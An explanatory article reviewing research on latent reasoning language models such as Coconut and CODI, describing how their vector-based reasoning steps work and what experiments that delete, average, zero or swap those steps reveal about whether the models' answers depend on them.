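# Can Latent Reasoning Steps Be Removed or Replaced Without Changing a Model's Answer?

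## How a latent reasoning model reaches an answer

A latent reasoning model is a language model that works through the intermediate steps of a problem as vectors of numbers, not words, before writing its answer. The usual alternative is a chain of thought, in which the model writes out its steps as text. Latent steps require less computation because a few vectors can replace dozens of words, and the model doesn't have to put every intermediate result into words. But people can't read the vectors, so researchers mostly study what they do by deleting them, overwriting them, or swapping in vectors from another problem, then checking whether the answer changes. Often it doesn't, and several studies from late 2025 and 2026 investigate why.

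Most of the evidence comes from models trained with one of two methods. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) introduced the first, Coconut (short for "chain of continuous thought"), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025) introduced the second in *CODI*, replacing Coconut's many training stages with a single one. The models are small, mostly versions of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters or of a Llama model with about a billion. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) adds a Qwen model with 4 billion, and the largest that Hao and colleagues tried has 8 billion. The models usually take six latent steps.

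### From question to next word

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token has an embedding, a vector that represents it inside the network (768 numbers long in GPT-2 small, 2,048 in the small Llama). A transformer, the standard architecture, sends these vectors through a stack of layers, twelve of them in GPT-2 small. In each layer, attention lets every position draw information from the positions before it, and a small feed-forward network then transforms each position separately. What comes out of the top at position t is the last hidden state, h_t. Multiplying h_t by an output matrix W gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

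p(next token) = softmax(W h_t)

The model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats.

At each layer, attention uses a key and a value for each position. The key determines how strongly later positions attend to that position, and the value is what they receive from it. Since later tokens can't alter earlier positions, the model computes keys and values once and stores them in the key-value cache. When it writes the answer, the model reads the question's entries in that cache at every layer. Entries from the upper layers also contain whatever the model has already worked out while processing the question, which might be anything from very little to the answer itself.

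A forward pass has a fixed depth, which limits how many operations the model can perform in sequence before it outputs a token. A written chain of thought gets around this limit because each written token starts another pass that can build on the results of the last. This takes more time and creates a bottleneck, because only the chosen token is fed back into the first layer, regardless of what else h_t contained.

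### What changes in a latent step

A latent step removes the bottleneck. The model skips W, chooses no token, and feeds the last hidden state back as the next input. In the notation of Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*:

e_(t+1) = g(h_t)

Here e_(t+1) is the input vector at the next position. In Coconut, g returns h_t unchanged, because h_t has already passed through the network's final normalisation, which keeps it from being too large to serve as an input. In CODI, g is a small trained two-layer network followed by a normalisation. In both models, the new vector need not match the embedding of any word. It passes through all the layers, attending to the question and to earlier latent steps. This adds keys and values to the cache and produces the hidden state for the following step.

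A special token after the question switches the model into latent reasoning, and another switches it back to writing. Hao and colleagues tried training a classifier to decide when the latent steps should stop. It worked about as well as always running the same number of steps, so they kept the number fixed, and most later work does the same. Latent reasoning is faster than a written chain. On grade-school arithmetic, Shen and colleagues measured 0.17 seconds per problem for GPT-2 with a written chain, 0.062 for CODI, and 0.035 for a model that answers immediately.

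### The test problems

ProsQA is a set of logic puzzles that Hao and colleagues designed to require search. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach, 2026) includes a miniature version that is enough to follow most of the experiments. If Rex is a dax, every dax is a wug, every dax is also a zug, and every wug is a blicket, is Rex a blicket or a gorple? Rex is a blicket, and the route to that answer runs from Rex to dax to wug to blicket. The correct next category after dax is "wug", "zug" is a neighbour that leads nowhere, and "blicket" is the target.

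Real ProsQA puzzles are bigger. On average, they have 23 names and categories, 36 rules linking them, and a shortest route of 3.8 steps. The program that generates them guarantees a route to the right option and none to the wrong one, and it shuffles the order of the two options. A model that guesses is right half the time, so 50% is the baseline for judging an accuracy in the seventies. PrOntoQA is an older, similar set of true-or-false puzzles with six reasoning steps and generally fewer distracting branches.

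Nearly all arithmetic experiments train on GSM8K-Aug, an enlarged set of about 385,000 school word problems whose solutions are bare equations, and test on the 1,319 test problems of the original GSM8K. In one example from the CODI paper, Walt walks 4 miles on Monday and six times as far on Tuesday, and by the end of Wednesday he has walked 41 miles in total. The model must find how far he walked on Wednesday. The written steps are 4 × 6 = 24, then 4 + 24 = 28, then 41 − 28 = 13. The model has to produce the number itself rather than choose between two options, so lucky guesses are rare.

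### How Coconut training works

Coconut first trains a model on ordinary written reasoning, then replaces the written steps with latent ones, one at a time from the beginning. On the Rex puzzle, stage 0 would train on the question, the three sentences "Rex is a dax", "Every dax is a wug" and "Every wug is a blicket", and the answer. Stage 1 would replace the first sentence with a latent step, stage 2 would replace the first two sentences with two latent steps, and stage 3 would leave no written reasoning between the question and the answer.

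At stage k, k × c latent steps replace the first k written steps. Hao and colleagues set c to 1 for the logic puzzles and ran six stages, because the longest solutions have six steps. For arithmetic, they set c to 2 and ran three stages, then added a final stage that removes any written steps remaining in long solutions. Both schedules end at six latent steps, and even the short Rex puzzle would get six at test time.

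The loss, the quantity that training reduces, is computed only on the written tokens after the latent steps. Training therefore improves a latent vector only by making it more useful for predicting those tokens. Hao and colleagues state that this objective does not push a latent step to encode the sentence it replaced. They consider this an advantage because the model may find something better to encode. In the final stage, the answer is the only text left after the latent steps, so the loss does not directly reward reasoning.

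The training stages affect accuracy. When Hao and colleagues began training at the last stage, with latent steps but no gradual replacement, the model scored 14.4% on GSM8K and 76.1% on ProsQA, no better than a model trained without any reasoning steps.

### How CODI training works

CODI gets by without stages. The same network learns two tasks side by side, which Shen and colleagues call teacher and student. As teacher it learns to produce the written steps and the answer. As student it gets the question, runs six latent steps, and learns to produce the answer. The training loss adds up three parts:

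L = α L_teacher + β L_student + γ L_KD

The first two terms are ordinary prediction losses for the two tasks. The third, the distillation term, applies only at the colon in "The answer is:", just before the answer begins. It is the absolute difference between the teacher's and student's hidden states at that colon, averaged over the layers. Minimizing it moves the student's hidden states towards the teacher's, which are held fixed for this term. The justification is a derivation, with simplified attention, in which the written steps influence the colon's hidden state mainly by adding a shift to it. If so, the student can learn to reproduce the shift without the written steps.

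The teacher's input omits the last written step. For Walt's problem, it includes 24 and 28 but not the equation that ends in 13. With that equation, the teacher could copy 13 straight to the colon, leaving little reasoning in the hidden state for the student to match. Including the last step lowers GPT-2's accuracy on GSM8K from 43.7% to 31.7%. Removing the distillation term instead lowers it to 24.5%, not far above the 19.1% of a model with no reasoning steps.

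CODI constrains the network's state after the latent steps have finished, but sets no target for any individual latent step. For this reason, Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, classify both Coconut and CODI as weakly supervised methods, in which training shapes the latent steps only through their effects on later computation.

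### Two models for comparison

Coconut differs from a plain question-and-answer model in at least two ways: it feeds vectors back as input, and it was trained with the staged curriculum. Two variants help separate the effects of these differences.

The pause-token control keeps Coconut's training curriculum but replaces each hidden state that Coconut would feed back as input with a learned token that is the same for every question. Hao and colleagues included it in their original experiments, and Aswal and colleagues use it as their control for recurrence. The extra positions still attend to the question and do some computing. But their inputs are known in advance, so the network can process them all in one parallel pass. They add no sequential depth, because the top layer's output at one position isn't fed into the bottom layer at the next.

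Mixed-stage Coconut keeps the feedback but disrupts the curriculum. Each training example has a 0.3 probability of coming from a stage other than the current one, so late in training the model still sees problems with fewer latent steps and more written reasoning than its schedule calls for. A pattern credited to latent reasoning can't come from the feedback if it also appears in the pause-token control, and it depended on the order of training if it disappears in mixed-stage Coconut.

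### The claim of 2024

Hao and colleagues proposed that Coconut's latent steps search several paths at once, a pattern called breadth-first search. In a written chain, the sentence after "Rex is a dax" names either wug or zug, and a wrong choice is hard to reverse. A vector could in principle represent both. The first latent step might represent everything one rule away from dax and the second everything two rules away, with dead ends fading in later steps.

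Hao and colleagues probed the model by cutting the latent steps short, making it continue in writing, and recording the probability it gave each category as the next one. In one puzzle, the most probable category after one latent step was "lempus", at 0.33. After two steps it was "rorpus", which lies on a different branch, at 0.87. They took this as a sign that the model had kept more than one branch available. Over the whole test set, the probabilities were spread out after the first latent step and more concentrated after the second.

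The other support was accuracy. These are their percentages of correct answers, all with GPT-2:

| Model | GSM8K | PrOntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written chain of thought | 42.9 | 98.8 | 77.5 |
| No reasoning steps | 16.5 | 93.8 | 76.7 |
| Coconut | 34.1 | 99.8 | 97.0 |
| Pause-token control | 24.1 | 100.0 | 96.6 |

On ProsQA, the task built for search, Coconut beat written reasoning by almost 20 points and used far fewer tokens. The pause-token control, in the last row of the same table, does practically as well. The search explanation does not easily explain this result, because the control feeds nothing back and so cannot carry a search forward from one latent step to the next in the way proposed. Hao and colleagues noticed that the variants scored highly on the logic tasks and suggested that computing capacity may not be the bottleneck there. On arithmetic, by contrast, feeding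 the vectors back scores 10 points higher than using pause tokens, although written reasoning stays well ahead of both.

The size of the gap also depends on the written baseline. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, repeated the training with GPT-2 and got 98.0% on ProsQA for Coconut and 74.2% for the written chain, close to the original results. With a one-billion-parameter Llama model, the written chain reached 95.2% and Coconut 97.6%. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues report 85.3% for GPT-2 with a written chain. Much of the advantage reported in 2024 may therefore be due to a small GPT-2 planning poorly in writing. The search claim is best treated as the starting point of this literature, and several of the 2026 studies test it directly.

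### Two routes to the answer

Information can get from the question to the answer in two ways. It can go through the latent steps, where the question shapes the first latent vector, that vector shapes the next, and the answer position attends to the result. It can also go directly, because the answer position attends to the question's entries in the key-value cache.

The direct route from the question to the answer is built into these models. In Cui and colleagues' formulation, the model computes each answer token from the question's embeddings, the latent steps and the answer so far. Coconut's equations have the same form. In CODI, the student's loss is based on the probability of the answer given both the question and the latent steps, and the published code passes the cache intact from the question through to the answer. A designer could close the direct route by hiding the question from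 the answer positions, but neither Coconut nor CODI does this, and neither method's loss penalises answers that come directly from the question. CODI's distillation term does not favour either route, since the student's hidden state at the colon before the answer can match the teacher's through either one.

A model that writes out its reasoning can also go directly from the question to the answer without using the steps. But if it was trained on written steps, it has to produce each one correctly as text, whether or not the answer depends on it.

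A model that works as its designers hoped may still need the direct route from the question to the answer as well as the route through the latent steps. In Shen and colleagues' record of Walt's problem, the position that produces 13 attends to "41" in the question and to a latent step whose nearest word is "28". Attention weights don't prove that the model used either number, but the pattern would make sense if the latent steps supplied the running total and the model subtracted it from the number in the question.

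It therefore helps to distinguish two properties of a latent step. A latent step is necessary for an answer if removing or neutralising it, with everything else unchanged, changes the answer. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues describe the removal of all latent steps as a "do" operation, the term in causal inference for setting a variable by hand instead of observing its value. A latent step is sufficient if it can produce the answer on its own, in a setting that would otherwise have led to a different one. Activation patching, in which researchers copy hidden states from one run into another, comes closest to testing this. Aswal and colleagues run the model on a partner question with a different answer, patch in the latent steps from the original question, and measure how far the original answer returns. Both properties can apply to a single step or to all six together, and the results may differ.

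Walt's 28 could be necessary without being sufficient, because 28 alone doesn't determine 13. The opposite case, in which a step is sufficient but not necessary, causes more confusion when interpreting experiments. Suppose the network has already arrived at "blicket" by the time it finishes processing the question about Rex, and the latent steps then work it out again, in a way that would have been enough by itself. Either route is then sufficient, which is called overdetermination. Deleting the latent steps doesn't change the model's answer. This shows that the steps weren't necessary for this answer, but not whether they did anything when they were present.

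## What happens when latent steps are removed

The simplest way to test whether latent steps are necessary is to remove them. In deletion, the model answers the question with no latent steps. In early stopping, it runs only the first few and then answers. Both tests take a model trained with its full set of latent steps, usually six, and reduce the number at test time without changing the model's weights.

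Coconut complicates the procedure slightly because written steps follow the latent ones in the earlier stages of its training. A model that stops after two latent steps might therefore write out the rest of its reasoning before answering, and a correct answer would then depend partly on that written reasoning. Dilgren and Wiegreffe prevent this by inserting the token that ends latent reasoning and forcing the model to give its final answer. When Cui and colleagues gave GPT-2 fewer latent steps than usual on arithmetic problems and left it free to write, it still often answered without writing out the remaining steps. They suspect that the late stages of training, which have little or no text between the latent steps and the answer, override what the model learned earlier.

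### First match and stable match

Dilgren and Wiegreffe stop each model after zero to five latent steps and compare each answer with the one it gives after all six. The six-step answer is the reference even when it is wrong, so the test measures dependence on the latent steps separately from accuracy. The first match is the smallest number of steps at which the two answers agree. The stable match is the smallest number at which they agree and also agree for every larger number of steps.

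Suppose a model gave these answers to the problem about Walt's walks, where the correct answer is 13:

| Latent steps | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 37 | 28 | 13 | 17 | 13 | 13 | 13 |

The first match comes after two steps, or 33% of the six steps. But the answer changes again at three, so the stable match comes at four steps, or 67%. A model that answered 13 from the start would score 0% on both measures, and one that reached 13 only after the sixth step would score 100%. The stable match is more reliable for logic puzzles, because with two possible answers a model will often match its final answer by chance and then switch.

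For comparison, the same test on written-reasoning models removes whole steps from the chain. These are the average stable matches, as percentages of the full reasoning:

| Base model | Task | Written chain | Coconut | CODI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | ProsQA | 97.7 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| GPT-2 | PrOntoQA | 47.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| GPT-2 | GSM8K-Aug | 99.3 | 69.0 | 53.6 |
| Llama, 1 billion | ProsQA | 74.7 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
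| Llama, 1 billion | PrOntoQA | 54.7 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Llama, 1 billion | GSM8K-Aug | 90.6 | 22.5 | 37.7 |

On the two sets of logic puzzles, the latent reasoning models rarely need any of their latent steps, while the written-reasoning models need between 47% and 98% of their written steps. For GPT-2 with Coconut on ProsQA, the average share of steps needed and its standard deviation are both zero, which implies that the model gave each of the 500 test puzzles the same answer at every number of steps. Chance can't explain this, because if the answer without latent steps were unrelated to the six-step answer, the two would agree on only about half of the puzzles.

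On GSM8K-Aug, every model needs at least some of its latent steps. GPT-2 with Coconut needs a little over four of the six on average, and Llama with Coconut needs between one and two. The number varies widely between problems, with standard deviations above 30 points for all the latent reasoning models. Some problems need few or no latent steps, while others need most of them. The low average for Llama with Coconut is less surprising given how little accuracy there is to lose by stopping early. The model solves 35.7% of the GSM8K test problems, compared with 30.1% for a Llama that Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained to answer immediately.

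The latent steps might still help on logic puzzles without changing the answer, for instance by making the right answer more probable. To check, Dilgren and Wiegreffe measured how probable the answer the model gives after six steps already was after each smaller number of steps. On ProsQA and PrOntoQA, this probability averages close to 1 even with no latent steps, so there is almost no room for improvement. On GSM8K-Aug, it rises as the model runs more latent steps. The probabilities of the other candidate tokens also stay fairly stable on the logic puzzles and shift considerably on arithmetic.

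### Comparing the two candidate answers

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues reach a similar result for ProsQA without asking the model to write anything. Each puzzle offers two options, so they delete all the latent steps and compute how probable the model finds each complete answer, such as "Rex is a blicket" and "Rex is a gorple". The probability of an answer y to a question x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. In logarithms, the product becomes a sum:

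log p(y | x) = Σ log p(y_m | x, y_1, …, y_(m−1))

The answer with the higher log probability counts as the model's choice. If the model had to generate text instead, removing its usual latent steps might lead to a malformed answer even when it gives the right option a higher probability. Comparing probabilities avoids this problem, but it is also a slightly easier test, because the model is scored as correct if it gives "blicket" a higher probability than "gorple", even if it would have generated some third category.

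They ran the test on GPT-2 and on three sizes of SmolLM2, a family of small open models, all fine-tuned with Coconut:

| Model | Accuracy with latent steps | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| SmolLM2, 135 million | 93.3 | 92.3 |
| SmolLM2, 360 million | 98.7 | 98.0 |
| SmolLM2, 1.7 billion | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The largest drop, 1.0 point, is three of the 300 validation puzzles. The four models come from separate training runs and two model families, so the result is unlikely to be specific to one GPT-2 checkpoint. It does depend on starting from a pretrained model, since small models that Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained from scratch lose much of their accuracy without latent steps. Cui and colleagues also find that the accuracy of Coconut and CODI on ProsQA barely changes as latent steps are reduced to zero, but CoLaR, which supervises its latent steps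 more strongly, falls to near chance.

Overall accuracy can stay the same when latent steps are removed, even if answers to individual puzzles change. Among 500 test puzzles, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found 17 that a Coconut model answers correctly with latent steps and incorrectly without them. The model is usually confident in the target category after reading the question, but on these puzzles it isn't. They suggest that latent steps may be needed in a few cases like these, perhaps because feeding the hidden state back strengthens a weak preference for the right answer. The 17 puzzles are 3.4% of the test set, whereas the GPT-2 model that Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained seems to have had none. Models trained with the same recipe can therefore differ on rare hard puzzles, even if their overall accuracy looks identical.

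### What an unchanged answer means

Someone who wants only the answer may just need to know that the latent steps were unnecessary, because the model could skip them and save computation. Dilgren and Wiegreffe suggest designing these systems to stop latent reasoning once the answer is stable.

The result also counts against the strongest version of Hao and colleagues' search hypothesis, since a model that scores just as well without latent steps doesn't need to search in them at test time to get that score. But Dilgren and Wiegreffe leave open the possibility that the model searches while it processes the question, before any latent step begins, or that it searches in the latent steps when they are available and reaches the answer some other way when they aren't.

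If the answer stays the same after the latent steps are deleted, that doesn't show the steps did nothing when they were present, because the model may have had another way to reach it. For this reason, Aswal and colleagues object to studies that sort latent steps into "used" and "bypassed". Testing whether a step has any influence when present requires changing its content while leaving it in place.

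Researchers therefore disagree about whether to interpret latent steps that a model doesn't need. Dilgren and Wiegreffe recommend first establishing that the steps are necessary on a task, and for that reason they interpret them only on arithmetic. Aswal and colleagues continue to study the latent steps of models that can solve ProsQA without them. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's approach is better suited to explaining high accuracy, since unnecessary steps can't account for it, while Aswal and colleagues' is better suited to explaining what happens in an ordinary run, with all the steps in place.

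Early stopping is also limited because it only removes steps from the end. Stopping after two steps tests whether the model needs steps three to six as a group, but it doesn't test whether the model needs step two when all the others are present.

### Deletion on arithmetic

Aswal and colleagues deleted the latent steps from Coconut, CODI and both comparison models, on ProsQA and on GSM8K. The table gives accuracy with six latent steps and with none:

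| Model | ProsQA, six | ProsQA, none | GSM8K, six | GSM8K, none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| GPT-2, CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |
| GPT-2, pause-token control | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |
| GPT-2, mixed-stage Coconut | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 |
| Llama, Coconut | 99.6 | 99.6 | 33.2 | 12.1 |
| Llama, CODI | 99.8 | 99.8 | 44.6 | 23.5 |
| Llama, pause-token control | 99.8 | 99.8 | 26.8 | 3.9 |
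| Llama, mixed-stage Coconut | 99.8 | 99.8 | 51.7 | 49.4 |

On ProsQA, removing the latent steps lowers Coconut's accuracy from 98.0% to 97.8%, a net change of one puzzle in 500. GPT-2 with CODI stays at 80.0%, but this is limited evidence because GPT-2 models without any reasoning steps already score about 76%, so the latent steps were adding little. Llama with CODI is more informative because it solves nearly every puzzle and loses no accuracy. The only noticeable drop is 4.2 points, for mixed-stage Coconut on GPT-2, and it does not occur on Llama.

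Deleting the latent steps lowers the arithmetic accuracy of GPT-2 with Coconut by 28 points, more than three quarters of its original accuracy, and that of CODI by about 16 points. The statistical uncertainty on each arithmetic score is at most 2.7 points either way, far smaller than these losses, so the latent steps are clearly necessary for many of the answers.

Not all of the 28-point drop can be attributed to lost latent reasoning, though. Hao and colleagues found that GPT-2 solves about 16.5% of these problems when trained to answer immediately, while Coconut, which uses the same network, solves only 7.7% once its latent steps are deleted. This is likely because answering without any steps is unfamiliar to the model. Coconut and CODI train it to answer after written steps, latent steps, or a mixture of the two, but never after no steps at all. Some of the drop may come from this mismatch,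 but we can't tell how much from the size of the drop alone.

With all six positions, the pause-token control on Llama scores 26.8%, below the 30.1% that Dilgren and Wiegreffe got from a Llama trained to answer directly. The extra positions don't seem to have improved its arithmetic, yet deleting them reduces its accuracy to 3.9%. A model can apparently come to rely on having six positions before the answer without gaining much from them. This reliance varies between base models, since the same control on GPT-2 loses only 5 points when the positions are deleted.

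The mismatch makes the ProsQA results more striking. Answering a logic puzzle with neither latent nor written steps is just as different from what these models were trained to do, yet most of them lose no accuracy.

### The accuracy that remains

Accuracy after deleting some latent steps should also be compared with accuracy when the model has none. Cui and colleagues varied the number of latent steps at test time and found that accuracy on GSM8K generally rises with more steps. But CODI on Llama solves around 30% of the problems with no latent steps, compared with 55.6% in normal use. They interpret this as shortcut behaviour, meaning that CODI gets a substantial part of its performance from answering directly instead of reasoning step by step.

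The directly trained one-billion-parameter Llama solves 30.1% of these problems straight from the question, and CODI without latent steps does about as well. This suggests a more ordinary interpretation, in which a model of this size can solve about 30% of the problems without latent steps, and the latent steps account for the other 25 points or so. Many of the problems are short enough that solving them directly needn't involve any trick in the data. The two models may not solve the same problems, but their similar accuracy means that the remaining 30% is no evidence of an unusual shortcut specific to CODI.

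The match is less exact in other training runs. The Llama that Aswal and colleagues trained with CODI scores only 23.5% after deletion, below the direct-answer baseline. Their GPT-2 version scores 25.6%, well above the 16.5% to 19.1% that various groups report for GPT-2 models without reasoning steps. CODI's training may have improved GPT-2's ability to answer from the question alone, so accuracy after deletion can reflect the training method as well as the base model's abilities.

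### Why one model improves

The oddest result is that removing the latent steps raised the accuracy of mixed-stage Coconut on GPT-2 from 30.8% to 39.1%. The confidence intervals don't overlap, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance. Taken at face value, the result means the latent steps were making the model's arithmetic worse.

Another possible explanation is that mixed-stage Coconut writes out its reasoning when given a question without latent steps, because its training still includes fully written examples in the late stages. If so, the test replaces latent reasoning with written reasoning and doesn't measure how well the model answers without any reasoning.

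The scores fit this explanation. GPT-2 with a written chain gets 41.9% in the same experiments, close to the 39.1%. On Llama, mixed-stage Coconut gets 49.4% without latent steps, and the written chain gets 53.3%. Cui and colleagues had already seen similar behavior in a modified Coconut, which they trained with examples from earlier stages kept in the mix. When given fewer latent steps, that model wrote out the remaining reasoning before answering, while ordinary Coconut had often skipped it.

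This explanation is still inferred from training and accuracy, and it fits the ProsQA results less well, since mixed-stage Coconut on GPT-2 gets 91.8% there without latent steps, well above the written chain's 79.0%. Checking what the model writes before its answers would show whether the explanation is right. In any case, the improvement doesn't carry over to Llama, where accuracy falls slightly from 51.7% to 49.4%, so it is poor evidence that latent steps generally interfere with arithmetic.

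### When the right answer first appears

*Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* extends early stopping to CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, and compares it with GSM8K. The experiments cover Coconut and CODI on GPT-2, Llama and Qwen models. For each problem i, they find k_i, the earliest latent step after which the model gives the correct answer if it stops there. With N problems in total, the curve plots the cumulative solved fraction:

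S(k) = (number of problems with k_i ≤ k) / N

On CommonsenseQA, the curves usually climb over the first few steps and then level off. On GSM8K, they often keep climbing, in several cases up to the sixth step. The curves for stronger base models tend to start higher and level off sooner. The curves don't differ consistently between Coconut and CODI, so how early the right answer appears seems to depend more on the base model and the task than on the training method.

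S(k) counts a problem as solved from the first step at which the model gives the correct answer, even if the model later changes its answer. In the earlier example, Walt's problem counts as solved from step two, even though the model answers 17 at step three, and it would still count if 17 had been the final answer. The curve can therefore never fall, and its value at step six can be higher than the model's actual accuracy.

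Repeated guessing could inflate such a curve considerably. CommonsenseQA questions have five options, so a model that guessed at random after each of six steps would have an accuracy of 20% at every step but would guess correctly at least once on about 74% of questions (1 − 0.8⁶). Real answers vary less from step to step, so the actual inflation is probably much smaller. Guessing also matters less on GSM8K, where a random number is rarely correct. Still, a rising curve doesn't by itself prove that each extra step makes the model more accurate.

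The levelling off on CommonsenseQA is easier to interpret, because this bias pushes the curve up and can't flatten it. Few questions get their first correct answer in the later steps. But the curves begin at step one, so they can't show whether the answer was already available before the first latent step, as most ProsQA answers were.

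## What happens when latent steps are overwritten

Researchers overwrite latent steps by replacing the vector in one or more positions while keeping the positions themselves. Deleting the steps would remove the positions too, and a model that has always had six positions before its answer may then fail partly because they are missing.

In Walt's problem, suppose one latent step represents the running total of 28 miles. Replacing the step with zeros erases the total and everything else in the vector. Replacing it with an average over many problems keeps what such steps have in common but loses the 28. A step from another problem supplies a different number, perhaps 70, in a form the model may be able to use. Adding strong random noise disrupts the whole vector, while changing it along a few chosen directions can target the total and leave the rest unchanged.

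None of these replacements blocks every path from the latent steps to the answer. Each latent vector is the input to the next position, so replacing it changes only what the network computes from that position onwards. The cached keys and values for the question and earlier latent steps stay the same. If the answer doesn't change, the model may have relied on the question or on latent steps that were left unchanged.

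### Zeros

*Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* covers the simplest replacement. The experiment sets one latent step to zero, lets the model recompute the later steps, and compares the final answer with the one from an ordinary run. For N problems, the flip rate at step t is

Flip(t) = (number of problems whose answer changes when step t is set to zero) / N

On GSM8K, several models reach flip rates of about 0.1 to 0.2 or higher, while on CommonsenseQA the rates mostly stay below 0.1. Flip rates also vary from step to step, and several models are most sensitive in the middle of the sequence. Coconut generally has higher flip rates than CODI with the same base model, and stronger base models have lower flip rates under both methods.

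The gap between the tasks suggests that arithmetic depends more on latent steps, but counting flips may exaggerate the gap. A flip is any change of answer, including a change from one wrong number to another. GPT-2 gets more than half of the GSM8K problems wrong, and many of those answers probably have low confidence, so a small disturbance could easily change them. CommonsenseQA has only five options per question, which leaves fewer wrong answers to switch between. Stronger models give fewer wrong answers, which could also explain part of their lower flip rates.

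These rates are low compared with the effect of deleting all six steps. When Aswal and colleagues did that to GPT-2 with Coconut, it lost more than three quarters of its correct answers. The latent steps seem to be partly redundant with each other. If zeroing a step erases Walt's 28, the next step can still attend to the question and to earlier steps, and may recompute the total. The model also still computes at the zeroed position, which attends to everything before it at every layer, much like a pause token that the model never trained with.

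The flip rate also depends on what replaces the latent step. For CODI on Llama, *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* compares zeros with five alternatives: the average of all latent steps, the average for the given step, and random noise added to either average or to the original vector. The most sensitive steps are largely the same under each replacement, but the weaker and noisier ones typically change fewer answers.

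### Averages

A zero vector removes everything, including features that all latent steps share and that may only identify the type of input the network is receiving. Dilgren and Wiegreffe kept those features by averaging the latent vectors at each of the six positions over a validation set. They then used the same six averages in place of the model's own steps on every test problem, so the replacements can't contain anything specific to Walt.

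On ProsQA and PrOntoQA, this changes accuracy by between −0.1 and +0.2 percentage points. On arithmetic, it lowers accuracy for all four models, although by very different amounts. The table gives GSM8K accuracy, with the score of a model trained to answer immediately for comparison:

| Model | Own latent steps | Average steps | Direct-answer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Coconut | 33.1 | 7.1 | 16.8 |
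| GPT-2, CODI | 42.2 | 10.7 | 16.8 |
| Llama, Coconut | 35.7 | 29.9 | 30.1 |
| Llama, CODI | 56.0 | 31.0 | 30.1 |

Without question-specific latent steps, both Llama models fall to almost exactly the accuracy of a Llama that answers directly. This agrees with the earlier estimate that latent steps add about 25 points to CODI's accuracy on Llama, and it implies that they add about 6 points to Coconut's.

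GPT-2 falls well below its direct-answer baseline when average vectors replace its latent steps. With Coconut, it scores 7.1%, close to the 7.7% that Aswal and colleagues measured after deleting the steps. That earlier loss might have come from the missing positions, but accuracy is just as low when the positions are kept. Either Coconut's training weakens GPT-2's ability to answer directly, or the average vectors disrupt the model.

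The second possibility looks more likely for CODI. GPT-2 trained with CODI scored 10.7% when its latent steps were replaced with average ones, but a separately trained version with nearly the same normal accuracy scored 25.6% with no steps. An average step may therefore be worse than none. For example, it might resemble a typical intermediate result, and the model might use that result even though it would be wrong for almost every problem.

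Aswal and colleagues divide the vectors further to find out which part matters. They write the latent step of problem i at position t as

h_(i,t) = μ + (μ_t − μ) + (μ_i − μ) + r_(i,t)

Here μ is the average of all latent steps, μ_t is the average at one position across problems, and μ_i is the average over all the steps of one problem. The residual r_(i,t) is what remains, specific to both the problem and the step. The experiments remove one component at a time, or keep one and discard the others.

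For GPT-2 on arithmetic, keeping only the position average lowers accuracy more than keeping only any other component, in line with Dilgren and Wiegreffe's result. Removing the residual lowers accuracy more than removing any other component, while keeping only the residual has little effect. If the six steps merely repeated one summary of the problem, μ_i would contain that summary and removing the residual would do little harm. The useful content therefore seems to differ between steps, as it would if they held different intermediate results. The pattern is less clear on Llama, where each of these changes lowers arithmetic accuracy to some degree.

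### Steps from another question

Averaging may produce a vector unlike any real latent step, a problem that swapping avoids by using real steps from another question. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested swapping on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, much larger than those in most of this research. They trained each model on PrOntoQA, once with written reasoning and once with Coconut using five latent steps. They tested the models on MMLU, a large collection of four-option exam questions, and swapped the reasoning between randomly chosen questions.

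| Model | Written, own | Written, swapped | Coconut, own | Coconut, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 8B | 62.8 | 43.4 | 60.9 | 61.0 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 75.2 | 25.3 | 39.7 | 40.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2 | 37.3 | 71.3 | 69.9 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5 | 23.7 | 74.4 | 71.0 |

Swapping written reasoning lowers the score by 19 to 50 points, compared with at most 3.4 points for swapping latent steps. (The 75.2% for LLaMA 2 is somewhat suspect because it is identical to the score of the much stronger Qwen model and nearly twice LLaMA 2's score with Coconut.) Zhang and colleagues conclude that the latent steps are placeholders and that the base model does the reasoning directly.

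The result doesn't support such a broad conclusion, because the models were trained to use latent steps only on PrOntoQA. That training taught them to replace sentences such as "Max is a brimpus" with vectors. It didn't teach them to put anything useful about law or chemistry into those vectors, and many MMLU questions mainly test knowledge that the base model already has. If the latent steps contain nothing relevant to a question, moving them to another question can't do much harm.

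The comparison with written reasoning is also uneven. A written explanation of another question may end by naming an option, and the model may simply follow it. This would push accuracy towards 25%, the rate for random guessing, which is about where LLaMA 2 and Falcon end up. The large drop shows that these models follow the text in front of them, but it doesn't measure how much they needed their own reasoning.

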